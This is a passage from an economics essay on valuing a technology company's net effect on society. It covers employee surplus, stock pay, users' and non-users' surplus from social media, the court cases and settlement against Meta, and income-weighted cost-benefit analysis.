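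The accounts are more useful for comparing employers. Serafeim wants companies to disclose their paid leave, childcare and healthcare benefits. This disclosure would also help to estimate the surplus, because generous leave is worth money to a worker whose other offer has none.

He also asks for reports on workforce diversity, which can reveal harms that the employees' surplus leaves out. If a company unfairly turns away older applicants, they lose good jobs, but the surplus of the people it hires may be just as large. The rejected applicants are outsiders, so their losses should be counted among the harms to outsiders.

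### Meaning, friendship and status

Many people value their jobs for reasons other than money, such as friendship. Lamadon and colleagues' 13% already includes the value of these things, because they infer what a job is worth from how readily people would leave it for better pay. Adding a separate sum for friendship would count it twice. But an analyst who only compares two salaries does need to add it.

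Only the difference between the two jobs counts as a gain. The engineer would probably make friends at Alphabet too, but it would take her time to replace colleagues she has known for ten years. Friendship therefore adds little to a new employee's surplus but may add a lot to a long-serving employee's. Google's high place in Glassdoor's ranking does not show how much pay its staff would give up to stay, or how much they would have liked their next-best jobs.

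Status is harder to count because one person's gain can be another's loss. A job at Google may impress people partly because most applicants don't get one. If the engineer's new standing makes her friends feel less successful, part of her gain is a transfer from them. Respect for good work is different because colleagues can admire her code without thinking less of their own.

The value of meaningful work can depend on whether the worker's beliefs are true. Suppose an engineer at Lark, the made-up company from earlier, accepts $20,000 a year less than she could earn elsewhere because she believes the video feed helps families stay in touch. In fact, its main effect is to make teenagers lose sleep, and she would be horrified to find out. If welfare is how life feels, she has gained until she learns the truth. If it is getting what she would want if she knew the facts, as Harsanyi thought,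 she has given up the money for nothing. The first view is easier to apply, but the second better explains why she would feel cheated.

### Harm to staff and contractors

Workers' choices are a good guide to what they gain only if they know what they are choosing. If an engineer knows that she will be on call every other weekend, she can ask for more pay or take another job. Her surplus should account for both the extra pay and the lost weekends, because counting only the pay would make the job look better than it is.

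Content moderators may not know what the work will do to them, so they can take the job freely and still end up worse off. Suppose a moderator in Nairobi earns $1,500 a year more than she could elsewhere, but after two years develops a trauma disorder that she would have paid $20,000 to avoid. She gained $3,000 in pay but is $17,000 worse off overall. If one moderator in ten develops the disorder, ten of them together still gain $10,000. The average gain is $1,000, but nine of them gained $3,000 each and one lost $17,000.

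Analysts should not apply either the 13% or the 18% to these moderators, because both figures are for American workers and rely on the assumption that people can move freely to their next-best job. A moderator may stay because there is little other work, so staying is not necessarily a sign of satisfaction.

Employers' power over pay matters most in this situation. *Workers as Partners* (Del Prato and Fleurbaey, 2024) models firms that care about their workers' welfare as well as profit. Such firms don't use their power to hold down pay when jobs are scarce, but may do so when jobs are plentiful, because this doesn't harm workers then. By this standard, a company has more reason to be generous to moderators with few options than to engineers with several offers, which is nearly the opposite of how the technology industry pays people.

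In their model, when firms give workers more bargaining power, each worker gains more but the firms employ fewer people. A company can therefore raise its average surplus per employee while lowering the total surplus, which is the figure that belongs in its net effect.

### Shares and public offerings

Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a young technology company went public, selling its first shares on the stock market at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day.

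One of its engineers had received 1,000 shares as part of her pay a few years earlier, when they were worth $20 each. At the offer price, they were worth $83,000. Of that, $20,000 was pay for the year she received them. She gained the other $63,000 by owning the shares, just as an outside investor would have after buying 1,000 shares at $20.

An estimate of the owners' gains based on the value of the whole company already includes her $63,000. Adding it to the employees' gains as well would overstate society's total gain by $63,000. The simplest solution is to record the $20,000 as pay and the $63,000 as a return to owners, and to note how much of the owners' gain went to staff. An analyst who lists the $63,000 under employees instead has to subtract it from the owners' total.

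The money investors paid for the shares does not measure anybody's gain either, because they gave it up in exchange for the shares. If the engineer had sold her shares at $83, the buyer would have gained the first day's rise of about $14 a share instead of her. The share price also reflects the profits investors expect in later years, so an analyst who counts the rise in the price now should not count those profits again when they arrive.

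A single day's share price is a poor measure of what an employee gains. If the shares fell below the offer price within a week and then climbed to 45% above it, the engineer's 1,000 shares would rise in value from less than $83,000 to about $120,000 without any change in her work.

Her gain from choosing this company also depends on what she turned down. If her next-best offer came from another young company whose shares rose just as much, the windfall adds nothing to her surplus. If it was a hospital job with no shares, most of the $63,000 may count. She is still not typical of people who accept shares from young companies, because many of those companies fail and their shares become worthless.

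The earnings in Lamadon and colleagues' tax records include gains from exercised stock options, which workers used to buy shares at a price fixed earlier. A gain that built up over several years can therefore appear as one year's pay. Anyone estimating what a technology company's staff earn should separate these gains from ordinary pay before applying a percentage to the ordinary pay.

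## Measuring what users and non-users gain and lose

Most of the value of an innovation goes to people who do not work for the company behind it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Customers got nearly all the rest, mainly through lower prices as competitors copied the new methods.

Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to look for large gains outside Meta, but it cannot be used to measure them. Applying his share to Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion would imply that the public had gained about $2.7 trillion, or roughly $750 for each daily user. But the share is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and it covers only the extra profit that comes from innovation. Meta's profit also includes an ordinary return on its investments and anything it earns from facing little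 competition. In addition, Nordhaus did not subtract the harm that new products do to bystanders.

### What people want for giving up a free product

Meta's revenue does not measure what its users gain, because most of them pay nothing. Advertisers may pay far more to reach a man who barely likes Facebook than to reach a grandmother who would be miserable without it. Researchers measure users' surplus by offering them money to stop using a product.

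Researchers also need a way to get honest answers. In one common method, a person names the lowest payment she would accept to give up Instagram for a month, and a computer then makes a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gets the full offer and has to quit for the month. Otherwise she keeps her account and gets nothing. Her best choice is to name the amount Instagram is actually worth to her. Suppose that is $50 a month. If she asks for $80 and the computer offers $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she asks for $20 and it offers $30, she has to accept and ends up $20 worse off.

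*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2026) used methods of this kind in surveys of 19,923 American users. On average, people wanted $101 to give up Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. The paper estimates that each platform gives its American users a surplus of between $53 billion and $215 billion a year. Even the lowest figure is about 13 times the $4 billion or so that Meta's workforce might gain from its jobs.

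Specific friends and contacts account for only part of this value, from about 8% on X to 24% on Facebook. People cared most about contacts they lived with and much less about those they never met in person. They also valued a contact more if they were connected to the same person on another platform. Aral and colleagues take this as a sign that platforms complement each other, though it may partly be because close friends tend to connect on several platforms.

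All these payments compensate users for leaving while everyone else stays. That comparison is right for a user who is thinking of deleting her account, but not for judging whether society is better off with Instagram, because without Instagram her friends would not be on it either.

### Users who wish the product did not exist

A student might want $50 to leave Instagram mainly because she would miss the jokes, invitations and gossip her friends share there. If nobody used Instagram, she would have nothing to miss. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to separate this fear of missing out from the value of the product itself.

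Bursztyn and colleagues write a person's utility, meaning how well off she is in money terms, as uᵢ(xᵢ, X), where xᵢ is 1 if person i uses the product and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. They set uᵢ(0, 0), her utility when nobody uses it, at zero. They allow other people's use to affect a non-user, so uᵢ(0, X) can differ from zero, whereas most earlier research assumed it was always zero.

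This gives two measures of what a user gains from a product with price p:

Individual consumer surplus = uᵢ(1, X) − p − uᵢ(0, X)

Product market surplus = uᵢ(1, X) − p

Individual consumer surplus compares using the product with being the only one to leave, while product market surplus compares using it with a world in which nobody has it. A non-user's individual consumer surplus is zero, but her product market surplus is uᵢ(0, X), which is negative if other people's use makes her worse off.

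Suppose that, compared with a world without Instagram, the student is $10 worse off using it alongside her friends and would be $60 worse off if she alone left. Her individual consumer surplus is −10 − (−60) = $50, and her product market surplus is −$10. She would have to be paid $50 to leave by herself, but she would pay $10 to make Instagram disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It does not require addiction or bad judgement, since staying is the best choice open to her.

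They tested the idea in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. After a practice round about Uber, users of TikTok or Instagram went through three steps:

1. They chose between keeping their account and leaving for four weeks in return for various payments, while other students stayed.
2. They made the same choice on the assumption that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave for money.
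3. They chose whether all participating students at their university, themselves included, should leave or stay. Further choices with money attached showed how strongly they felt.

In the third step, the researchers promised the other students just enough money to make up for leaving, so a student could choose what was best for herself without worrying about imposing a loss on her classmates.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
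|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if others had also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users' average product market surplus | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users who preferred that everyone leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users' average product market surplus | −$65 | −$39 |

Both platforms greatly benefit their users by the standard measure, but on the measure relevant to whether the products should exist, the average user in the sample would be better off without either. The two measures differ by the cost of being the only one to leave, which is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. Non-users reported smaller losses, as we would expect if the people who most hate missing out are the ones who join.

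The result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median TikTok user would have paid about $10 to have everyone leave, but the median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid about $10 to agree to it. Instagram's average is negative because the minority of students who disliked it felt strongly.

A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), repeats the TikTok figures and puts the average loss at $43 when non-users are included. That figure gives non-users too much weight, because they made up nearly half of the final TikTok sample but only about a third of the students who started the survey. Giving them a weight of one third lowers the average loss to about $38.

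The second row of the table shows that the average student still wanted $39 to give up TikTok even if others had an offer to leave. Getting a group of friends to quit together might therefore not be a lasting fix, because each would be tempted to go back.

### How far to trust the result

Students might have voted against the platforms simply because they dislike big technology companies or think everyone spends too long on the phone. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps. The average product market surplus for maps was lower than the individual surplus, so students may have some of this general dislike. But it was still large and positive, so the method does not automatically make a product look harmful. The drop between the two measures was also much bigger for Instagram than for maps.

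The students' explanations also fit the theory. Among Instagram users who preferred a world without it, 76% said they stayed for fear of missing out. For TikTok, 40% gave that reason and another 33% mentioned addiction. Addiction is a separate reason to doubt the standard measure, because someone who can't stop using an app may want a lot of money to give it up even if it does her no good.

A more serious weakness is that the students chose whether to take part. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed, and the people who loved the apps most were probably more likely to refuse. In a survey, 57% of the Instagram users who took part said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by their size gives about 47%. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much students dislike Instagram,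 but the dislike is common even among those who refused.

The mass departure never took place either. The researchers had promised to arrange it only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and they did not reach that share at any university. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of a mass departure at about 45%, so many took it seriously. Those who thought it more likely did not like Instagram any more than the rest did.

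The students estimated that fellow students made up about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram, so even a mass departure from one campus would have left their other friends on the app. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that a complete shutdown would remove even more of the fear of missing out, so the true product market surplus may be lower still. But a student might enjoy a four-week break with her classmates and still regret losing the app for good.

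The baseline in this experiment is a world without one platform but with the rest of social media. Nearly all the users had accounts on several platforms, and a student who voted to remove TikTok could expect to keep Instagram. The result is therefore fairly close to a comparison between the company and a rival that would have taken its place, but it doesn't show whether the student would want to lose both platforms.

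College students are also a poor guide to what a 70-year-old gains from seeing photographs of her grandchildren. Aral and colleagues surveyed a much broader group but asked only about leaving while everyone else stayed. The best evidence would come from asking a group as broad as theirs whether everyone should leave. Without that evidence, $53 billion to $215 billion is a reasonable estimate of what Americans would want to be paid to leave a platform one at a time, but it could greatly overstate what the platform adds to their lives.

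### What happens to people who leave

Researchers can also observe how people fare without a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They reported being somewhat happier, and were less politically polarised but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and wanted less money to give it up again.

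The median participant had valued four weeks of Facebook at about $100, yet people felt better without it. Some may have underestimated how pleasant a break would be, which would explain why the price they asked fell afterward. But people also want things other than a good mood. A man may feel calmer without Facebook and still want to know that his cousin has had a baby. The payment he asks for giving up Facebook would include the loss of such news, which a happiness survey would miss.

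Two members of that team, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, later joined a larger group of researchers for an experiment before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left one of the platforms for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to just ahead of 52% of it.

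This effect is small, but it is an average. Everyone could have felt very slightly better, or 6% of people could have improved by a full standard deviation while the others did not change, which would be serious for those 6%. The participants were adults, so the experiment is weak evidence about fourteen-year-olds. As in Aral and colleagues' surveys, the people who left had friends who stayed, and any distress at missing out would have made leaving look worse than living in a world without the platform.

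### Effects on people without an account

Instagram can harm classmates, teachers and parents who don't use it, and neither payments to users nor surveys of users' moods measure this harm. Some of the best evidence of it comes from New Mexico's case against Meta. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the state's First Judicial District Court describes testimony from schools, doctors and police.

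An assistant principal in Albuquerque testified that students constantly checked social media in class, which distracted their teachers as well. If a class loses five minutes of a fifty-minute lesson this way, the school wastes a tenth of what it spends on that lesson. Students without phones lose those five minutes too. The head of another school testified that a criminal had blackmailed his son on Instagram when the boy was 15, and described the damage this did to the whole family.

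Police work is another example. Meta reports suspected child exploitation to the authorities, often without an employee viewing the material first. As a result, investigators in New Mexico need a warrant to open about 75% of its reports. The commander of the state's investigations unit said most of the reports were junk. An analyst could estimate the cost from officers' hours and wages, but would also have to count the children the useful reports help protect.

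It is harder to work out how much of the harm comes from Meta. A witness for the state acknowledged that Snapchat was the main platform for this kind of blackmail. The court also cited a 2024 survey in which 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily, compared with 57% for TikTok and 73% for YouTube. If Instagram had not existed, schools would still have lost some of the same time to those apps.

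Zachary Ward, an expert witness, told the court he had calculated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those with any mental health concern. The two figures imply that nearly half of all children in this age group had a concern, so the category must include many fairly mild problems.

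Ward used a state survey and adjusted for other causes it recorded. He also reviewed medical studies. But a survey cannot record everything that might make a teenager both unhappy and inclined to use her phone a lot. His estimate also covers all social media, so attributing all of it to Meta would overstate the harm the company did.

### What the court cases show

Courts and settlements have attached very large sums to Meta's conduct. None of them is an estimate of the total harm.

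| Sum | What determined it |
|---|---|
| $3 million in damages, Los Angeles | The harm to one young woman |
| A further $3 million, Los Angeles | Punishment of the companies |
| $375 million, New Mexico | 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each |
| $567 million, New Mexico | Five years of treatment, screening and prevention |
| Up to $17.1 billion, settlement with the states | A bargain, part of which depends on Meta's rivals |

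Only the first row is an attempt to put a value on harm that someone suffered. The jury found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in that harm, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies have appealed. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, and the jury did not have to consider any benefits the platforms have for other people.

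Thousands of similar suits are pending, but multiplying $3 million by the number of suits would not give the total harm. That estimate would probably overstate the harm to a typical user, since people who sue are likely to be worse off than most, and it would leave out the many harmed people who will never sue.

The $375 million penalty is a reasonable punishment for deception but a poor measure of illness, because it depends on how many young people Meta misled. The judge told the jurors to count people under 18 who had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The count could therefore include teenagers whom Instagram never harmed, and it would exclude those who became ill but would have joined anyway.

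The $567 million comes from the second part of the same case. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million of it will go to treatment for young people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the order to making a company pay for an environmental clean-up. The cost of a clean-up can differ greatly from the harm done. If $3,000 of therapy cures a depression that the patient would have paid $50,000 to avoid, the bill is 6% of the harm as she values it. The therapy also can't undo the year she spent ill. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS.

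A settlement reflects what each side expects to happen if the trial continues. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of having to pay $150 billion might pay $15 billion to end the case, even if it is sure it harmed nobody. The states might accept the same amount even if the harm was worth far more, because they could lose and get nothing.

The terms of Meta's settlement make it especially clear that the total does not measure harm to young people. Part of the money depends on whether rivals accept similar terms, but the harm that Instagram did to a teenager in 2021 cannot depend on what TikTok agrees to years later. MLex reports that the total also includes a payment over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was about the misuse of Facebook users' data.

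The cases are more useful for the internal documents they made public. According to an August 2022 Meta presentation cited by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% were using the app late at night. These figures are far better evidence of how common the problem was than any of the sums in the table. But they do not show how much sleep each teenager lost, or whether she would otherwise have stayed up watching YouTube.

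### The settlement and the trap

The changes Meta has agreed to make could do more for teenagers than the settlement money. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop showing these users how many likes a post has and silence their notifications at night and during school hours. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. The agreement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

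These rules may help with the fear of missing out because they apply to nearly all of a teenager's friends at once. A girl who puts her phone away at midnight by herself may worry about what her friends are saying, but she has less to miss if the app is closed to them too. She could not arrange this on her own, just as a single student could not get everyone at her university to leave TikTok.

Her friends could move to another app. If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nighttime block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition makes sense as a way to stop teenagers from moving to whichever app stays open, but it is useless as a measure of past harm.

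The limits also deprive some users of benefits. The New Mexico court found that social media helps people keep in touch with family and gives members of marginalised groups a community they may lack offline. A gay teenager in a small town might lose an hour a day with the only people he can talk to openly. An estimate of the settlement's effects should include his loss as well as the sleep other teenagers gain.

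### Effects that resist measurement

A large platform's political effects may be among its most important, and they are among the hardest to value. In the experiment before the 2018 election, people who left Facebook became less polarised. In the larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found that leaving Facebook or Instagram had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or trust in the result, though it reduced people's political activity, mostly online.

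Both experiments took individual users off the platform while everyone else in the country still had it, so they could not measure how the platform had changed newspapers, parties and candidates. Those changes would affect voters whether or not they had an account.

Even perfect measurements would not establish what the changes are worth. The people who left Facebook in 2018 held less polarised views on policy issues, but they also knew less about the news. Asking them what they would pay for either change would not capture its full value, because how they vote affects everyone in the country. A voter might pay nothing to become better informed, even if it would greatly benefit her neighbours.

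Many analysts leave out effects that are hard to measure. This amounts to valuing them at exactly zero, which is very unlikely to be correct, and it favours whichever side has effects that are easier to count. An analysis that includes users' surplus but omits politics will overstate the net benefit of a platform that damages democracy and understate that of one that helps people expose a corrupt mayor.

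Inventing a number can be just as misleading. Suppose a platform's measured benefits exceed its measured harms by $10 billion a year, and an analyst guesses that it also does $50 billion of damage to democracy each year. The net figure of −$40 billion looks like the result of careful research, but it is negative only because of the guess. Another analyst could just as easily guess $5 billion and report a net benefit of $5 billion.

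A better approach is to work out how large the missing effect would have to be to change the answer. In a country with 250 million adults, the platform's $10 billion advantage comes to $40 per adult a year. Readers can then ask whether the political damage to the average citizen is likely to exceed $40 a year, even if they disagree on the answer.

This approach works less well for rare disasters. If the platform adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of political violence that would cost the country $10 trillion, the expected loss is also $10 billion a year. In most years nothing would happen, and no survey or experiment lasting six weeks could detect the risk.

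## Putting gains and losses on one scale

An engineer's extra pay, a teenager's lost sleep and a grandmother's video calls come in different units, so an analyst needs a common scale to add them up. One option is plain money, which values a gain at what it is worth in dollars to the person who gets it. Another is income-weighted money, which counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A third is measured wellbeing, which relies on people's own ratings of how satisfied they are with their lives.

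The choice of scale can determine whether a company's benefits to its employees outweigh its harms to outsiders. Suppose a technology company called Heron employs 50,000 people at $300,000 a year each. If their employee surplus is 13% of pay, the US average that Lamadon and colleagues estimated, each gains $39,000 a year and the whole staff gains $1.95 billion. Heron also makes life slightly worse for 300 million people who don't use its products. In unweighted dollars, a loss of $6.50 a year to each of them cancels the staff's gain. With the income weights that the US government briefly recommended, a loss of 68 cents a year each is enough.

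### What people would pay

Plain money is the easiest scale to use, because wages, profits and medical bills are already in dollars. It also lets people decide how much something matters to them.

However, the amounts depend on whether economists ask what a person would pay to get something or what payment she would accept to go without it. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Vanderbilt University economist Viscusi (2025) points out that the two amounts should be similar in theory but are often very different in practice. He wants government agencies to ask what people would pay unless the agencies can show that asking what they would accept gives valid answers.

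That rule would cast doubt on most estimates of what social media is worth to its users, since they are based on how much money people would accept to leave. It would also understate some harms. A fourteen-year-old with $20 of pocket money cannot offer more than $20 to stop her classmates mocking her online, but she might refuse $1,000 to put up with it. An analyst can choose either question but should use the same one for gains and losses. Asking users what they would accept to lose an app, and non-users what they would pay to be rid of it, biases the result in the company's favour.

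A deeper problem is that rich people can pay more to avoid the same harm. A lawyer might pay $500 to stop a data centre humming outside her bedroom, while a cleaner who sleeps just as badly might pay $50. In unweighted dollars, moving the data centre from the lawyer's street to the cleaner's counts as a gain of $450.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

To correct for this, an analyst has to claim that $50 can matter as much to the cleaner as $500 does to the lawyer. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no scientific evidence could support such a claim. We can observe what each woman chooses and pays, but not whose relief is greater.

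Robbins told the story of a high-caste Brahmin who said to a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but he could not think of an experiment that would prove the Brahmin wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption rather than a scientific finding.

Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people compare each other's welfare all the time, often with good reason. A father with one spare concert ticket can usually tell which of his children would enjoy it more. He imagines being each child, with that child's tastes and history. If two people have similar bodies and react to things in similar ways, supposing that one feels ten times as much as the other is as arbitrary as doubting that other people have feelings at all. On this view, the Brahmin has to point to some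 difference between himself and the untouchable that would explain the gap, and he has none.

Harsanyi's reply is convincing against the Brahmin, but it does not give an exact exchange rate between the lawyer's welfare and the cleaner's. Individual differences matter less for a company's net effect, because it involves large groups. Some of Heron's engineers may get twice as much out of a dollar as others on the same salary. If such people are equally common among non-users, the differences cancel out when we compare the groups' averages.

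The comparison goes wrong only if the capacity to enjoy money is related to income. It might be, since people who care most about money may work hardest to earn it. But under the income weights used below, an engineer's dollar counts about a tenth as much as a typical non-user's. Counting the two dollars equally would be justified only if engineers were almost ten times as good at turning money into welfare.

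### Compensation that nobody pays

Kaldor and Hicks proposed their test in 1939 to avoid comparing people's welfare, such as by deciding whether an engineer enjoys a dollar more than a non-user does. If Heron's non-users lose $5 each, or $1.5 billion in all, Heron passes the test because its staff could compensate them in full and keep $450 million.

The main criticism is that the winners don't have to compensate the losers. The 300 million non-users are still $5 worse off, even though the engineers could have covered the loss. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes the test either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, nobody loses, so the change is a Pareto improvement and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the test gives the losers no reason to accept the result.

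The winners may not even be able to pay. If each payment cost $2 to process, compensating 300 million people would cost another $600 million, more than the $450 million left over. Heron's staff would then pass the test only because the test excludes processing costs.

Hicks argued that a society that applied the test to many decisions would eventually make nearly everyone better off, because people who lost from one decision would gain from another. This argument is reasonable for a city deciding where to build roads, but much weaker for Heron, because the same engineers gain every year and most non-users will never work for a technology company.

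Another defence is that governments can tax the gains and share them out. At a 40% tax rate, $780 million of the staff's surplus would go to the government. That money helps non-users only if the government spends it on them, and a Kenyan who doesn't use Heron gets nothing from American income tax.

The test doesn't really avoid comparing people either, because adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everybody. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance for analysing regulations, describes the traditional method as using equal weights and notes that calling the results "unweighted" is inaccurate.

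### Weighting by income

A distributional weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The usual formula is:

Weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^e

The formula is based on the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar to someone with income y is proportional to y^(−e), so a 1% rise in income reduces that value by about e%. The weight is the dollar's value to that person divided by its value to someone on the reference income. When e is 0, every dollar counts equally. When e is 1, a dollar counts half as much to someone with twice the income, and when e is 1.4, it counts about 38% as much.

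OMB used the US median income as the reference and judged 1.4 to be a reasonable value for e. With a rounded reference income of $60,000, the weight on a Heron employee's dollar is (60,000 ÷ 300,000)^1.4, or about 0.105. Each employee's $39,000 then counts as about $4,100, and the staff's combined $1.95 billion as about $205 million. A loss of 68 cents to each of 300 million non-users with incomes of $60,000 would equal that gain.

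Economists estimate e from choices such as buying insurance and saving, according to *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025). A homeowner who buys fire insurance gives up money in ordinary years to have more in a year when a fire would otherwise leave her poorer. The price she will pay indicates how much more a dollar would be worth to her then. Acland reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.0. The British Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but assumes 1.0 when comparing present with future benefits.

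| Value of e | Weight on an employee's dollar | Loss per non-user that cancels the staff's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain money) | 1 | $6.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | $1.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.145 | $0.94 |
| 1.4 | 0.105 | $0.68 |
| 1.6 | 0.076 | $0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0.040 | $0.26 |

Using weights at all changes the result more than the choice of e within Acland's range. Moving from unweighted dollars to the lowest value in that range cuts the cancelling loss by $5.56, and moving from the lowest value to the highest cuts it by another 68 cents.

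Acland warns that calculating an income group's weight from its middle income makes the weight too low, because weights fall steeply at first and then level off as income rises. Suppose half of Heron's staff earn $100,000 and the other half $500,000, each with a surplus of 13%. The average salary is still $300,000, but the cancelling loss rises from 68 to 81 cents.

Taxes make a bigger difference. The 68 cents is calculated as if employees keep their whole surplus. If 40% goes to the government, which spends it on people with incomes of $60,000, that part has a weight of 1 and the cancelling loss rises to about $3. OMB acknowledged that the right weight for government money depends on where it comes from or what it pays for, and that analysts often don't know this. Anyone who quotes the 68 cents should therefore say that it excludes taxes.

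With weights, transfers also no longer cancel out. Suppose a platform whose owners earn $200,000 charges an extra $100 to a shopkeeper who earns $40,000. Her loss counts as about $176 and their gain as about $19, so the fee makes society about $158 worse off. An analyst who uses weights has to include both sides of every transfer, as OMB instructed agencies to do.

### The dispute over official weights

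The 2023 Circular made the weights optional. Agencies could present a weighted estimate as their main result, but they also had to show the traditional one. They were not supposed to make the weighted estimate the main result if it was less informative, for example because they knew too little about who would bear the costs.

The new guidance began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024, and OMB withdrew it in February 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). President Trump had ordered the withdrawal and a return to the 2003 version on 31 January (White House, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). A companion circular on federal spending contained the same weights. OMB's director revoked it in April 2025 and brought back a version from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Agencies had little time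 to try the method. Acland worked at the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024 and took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Viscusi had reviewed the draft for OMB and urged it to drop the weights. He objects mainly that the weights reflected the Biden administration's view of how to value different people's gains, not society's. He also revives a version of Robbins's argument. Economists can work out how the value of money changes for one person as she gets richer, but their methods do not provide a common unit for comparing her with anyone else. Viscusi proposes that agencies report gains and losses for a standard set of income groups and leave politicians to decide whom to favour.

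Viscusi is right that there is no consensus behind 1.4. But leaving out the weights assumes that a dollar matters equally to an engineer on $300,000 and a cashier on $30,000, and there is no consensus behind that either. He could answer that traditional analysis is meant to measure efficiency rather than welfare. That is a good defence when an agency wants to know which waste sites it can clean up most cheaply, but it is less help for an estimate of a company's net effect, which is supposed to describe how well people's lives go.

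Viscusi also argues that government analyses already favour poorer people, because agencies use the same value for preventing a death whatever the victim's income. They derive this value from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. If 10,000 workers each need an extra $1,200 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of preventing one death is $12 million. Poorer workers generally accept less money for the same risk. Viscusi reports that the standard value is 1.9 times what agencies would use for a worker at the 10th percentile of income if they adjusted for income.

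OMB accepted part of this argument and told agencies not to apply income weights to deaths. The same caution applies to Heron. If an analyst values every case of depression at $50,000, whether the patient is rich or poor, also giving poorer patients a higher weight would correct for income twice.

Weights can also justify wasteful ways of helping people. With e at 1.4, a rule that costs Heron's engineers $9 for every $1 it gives to people on $60,000 would pass. Both groups would prefer that the engineers hand over $2 and keep the other $7. This is a strong objection to designing regulations around the weights when a government could use taxes instead. It matters less for judging what a company has already done, because nobody is choosing between Heron's past conduct and a cash payment.

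Acland argues that an analysis without income weights is biased against people with low incomes, because the same effect on someone's life is counted as fewer dollars when that person is poorer, as with the lawyer and the cleaner.

Acland's own concern is that the weights become extreme at very low incomes, which is a serious problem for companies with users in poor countries. With e at 1.4, a dollar lost by someone living on $2,000 a year counts as about $117, so 1.75 million such people losing $1 each would cancel the gains of all 50,000 Heron employees. Acland therefore never uses a weight above 5 or below 0.2. With those limits, 78 million such people would have to lose $1 each to cancel the employees' gains.

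He admits that these limits are arbitrary. They are also hard to defend when comparing people in different countries, because they treat a dollar as no more valuable to someone on $2,000 than to someone on $14,000. Still, about 85% of American households fall within the limits, and economists know little about how the value of money changes outside that range. The safest course is to report the result with and without the limits, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on a weight of 117.

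The US has dropped official weights, but Britain is encouraging their use. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to assessing public projects, includes distributional effects in a project's social value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* describes the new edition as encouraging weighting more strongly where relevant.

### Life-satisfaction years

Analysts can also measure gains and losses in life satisfaction instead of dollars. British surveys ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. A one-point rise for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, the Treasury expanded the Green Book's advice on wellbeing in 2020 and later published separate guidance.

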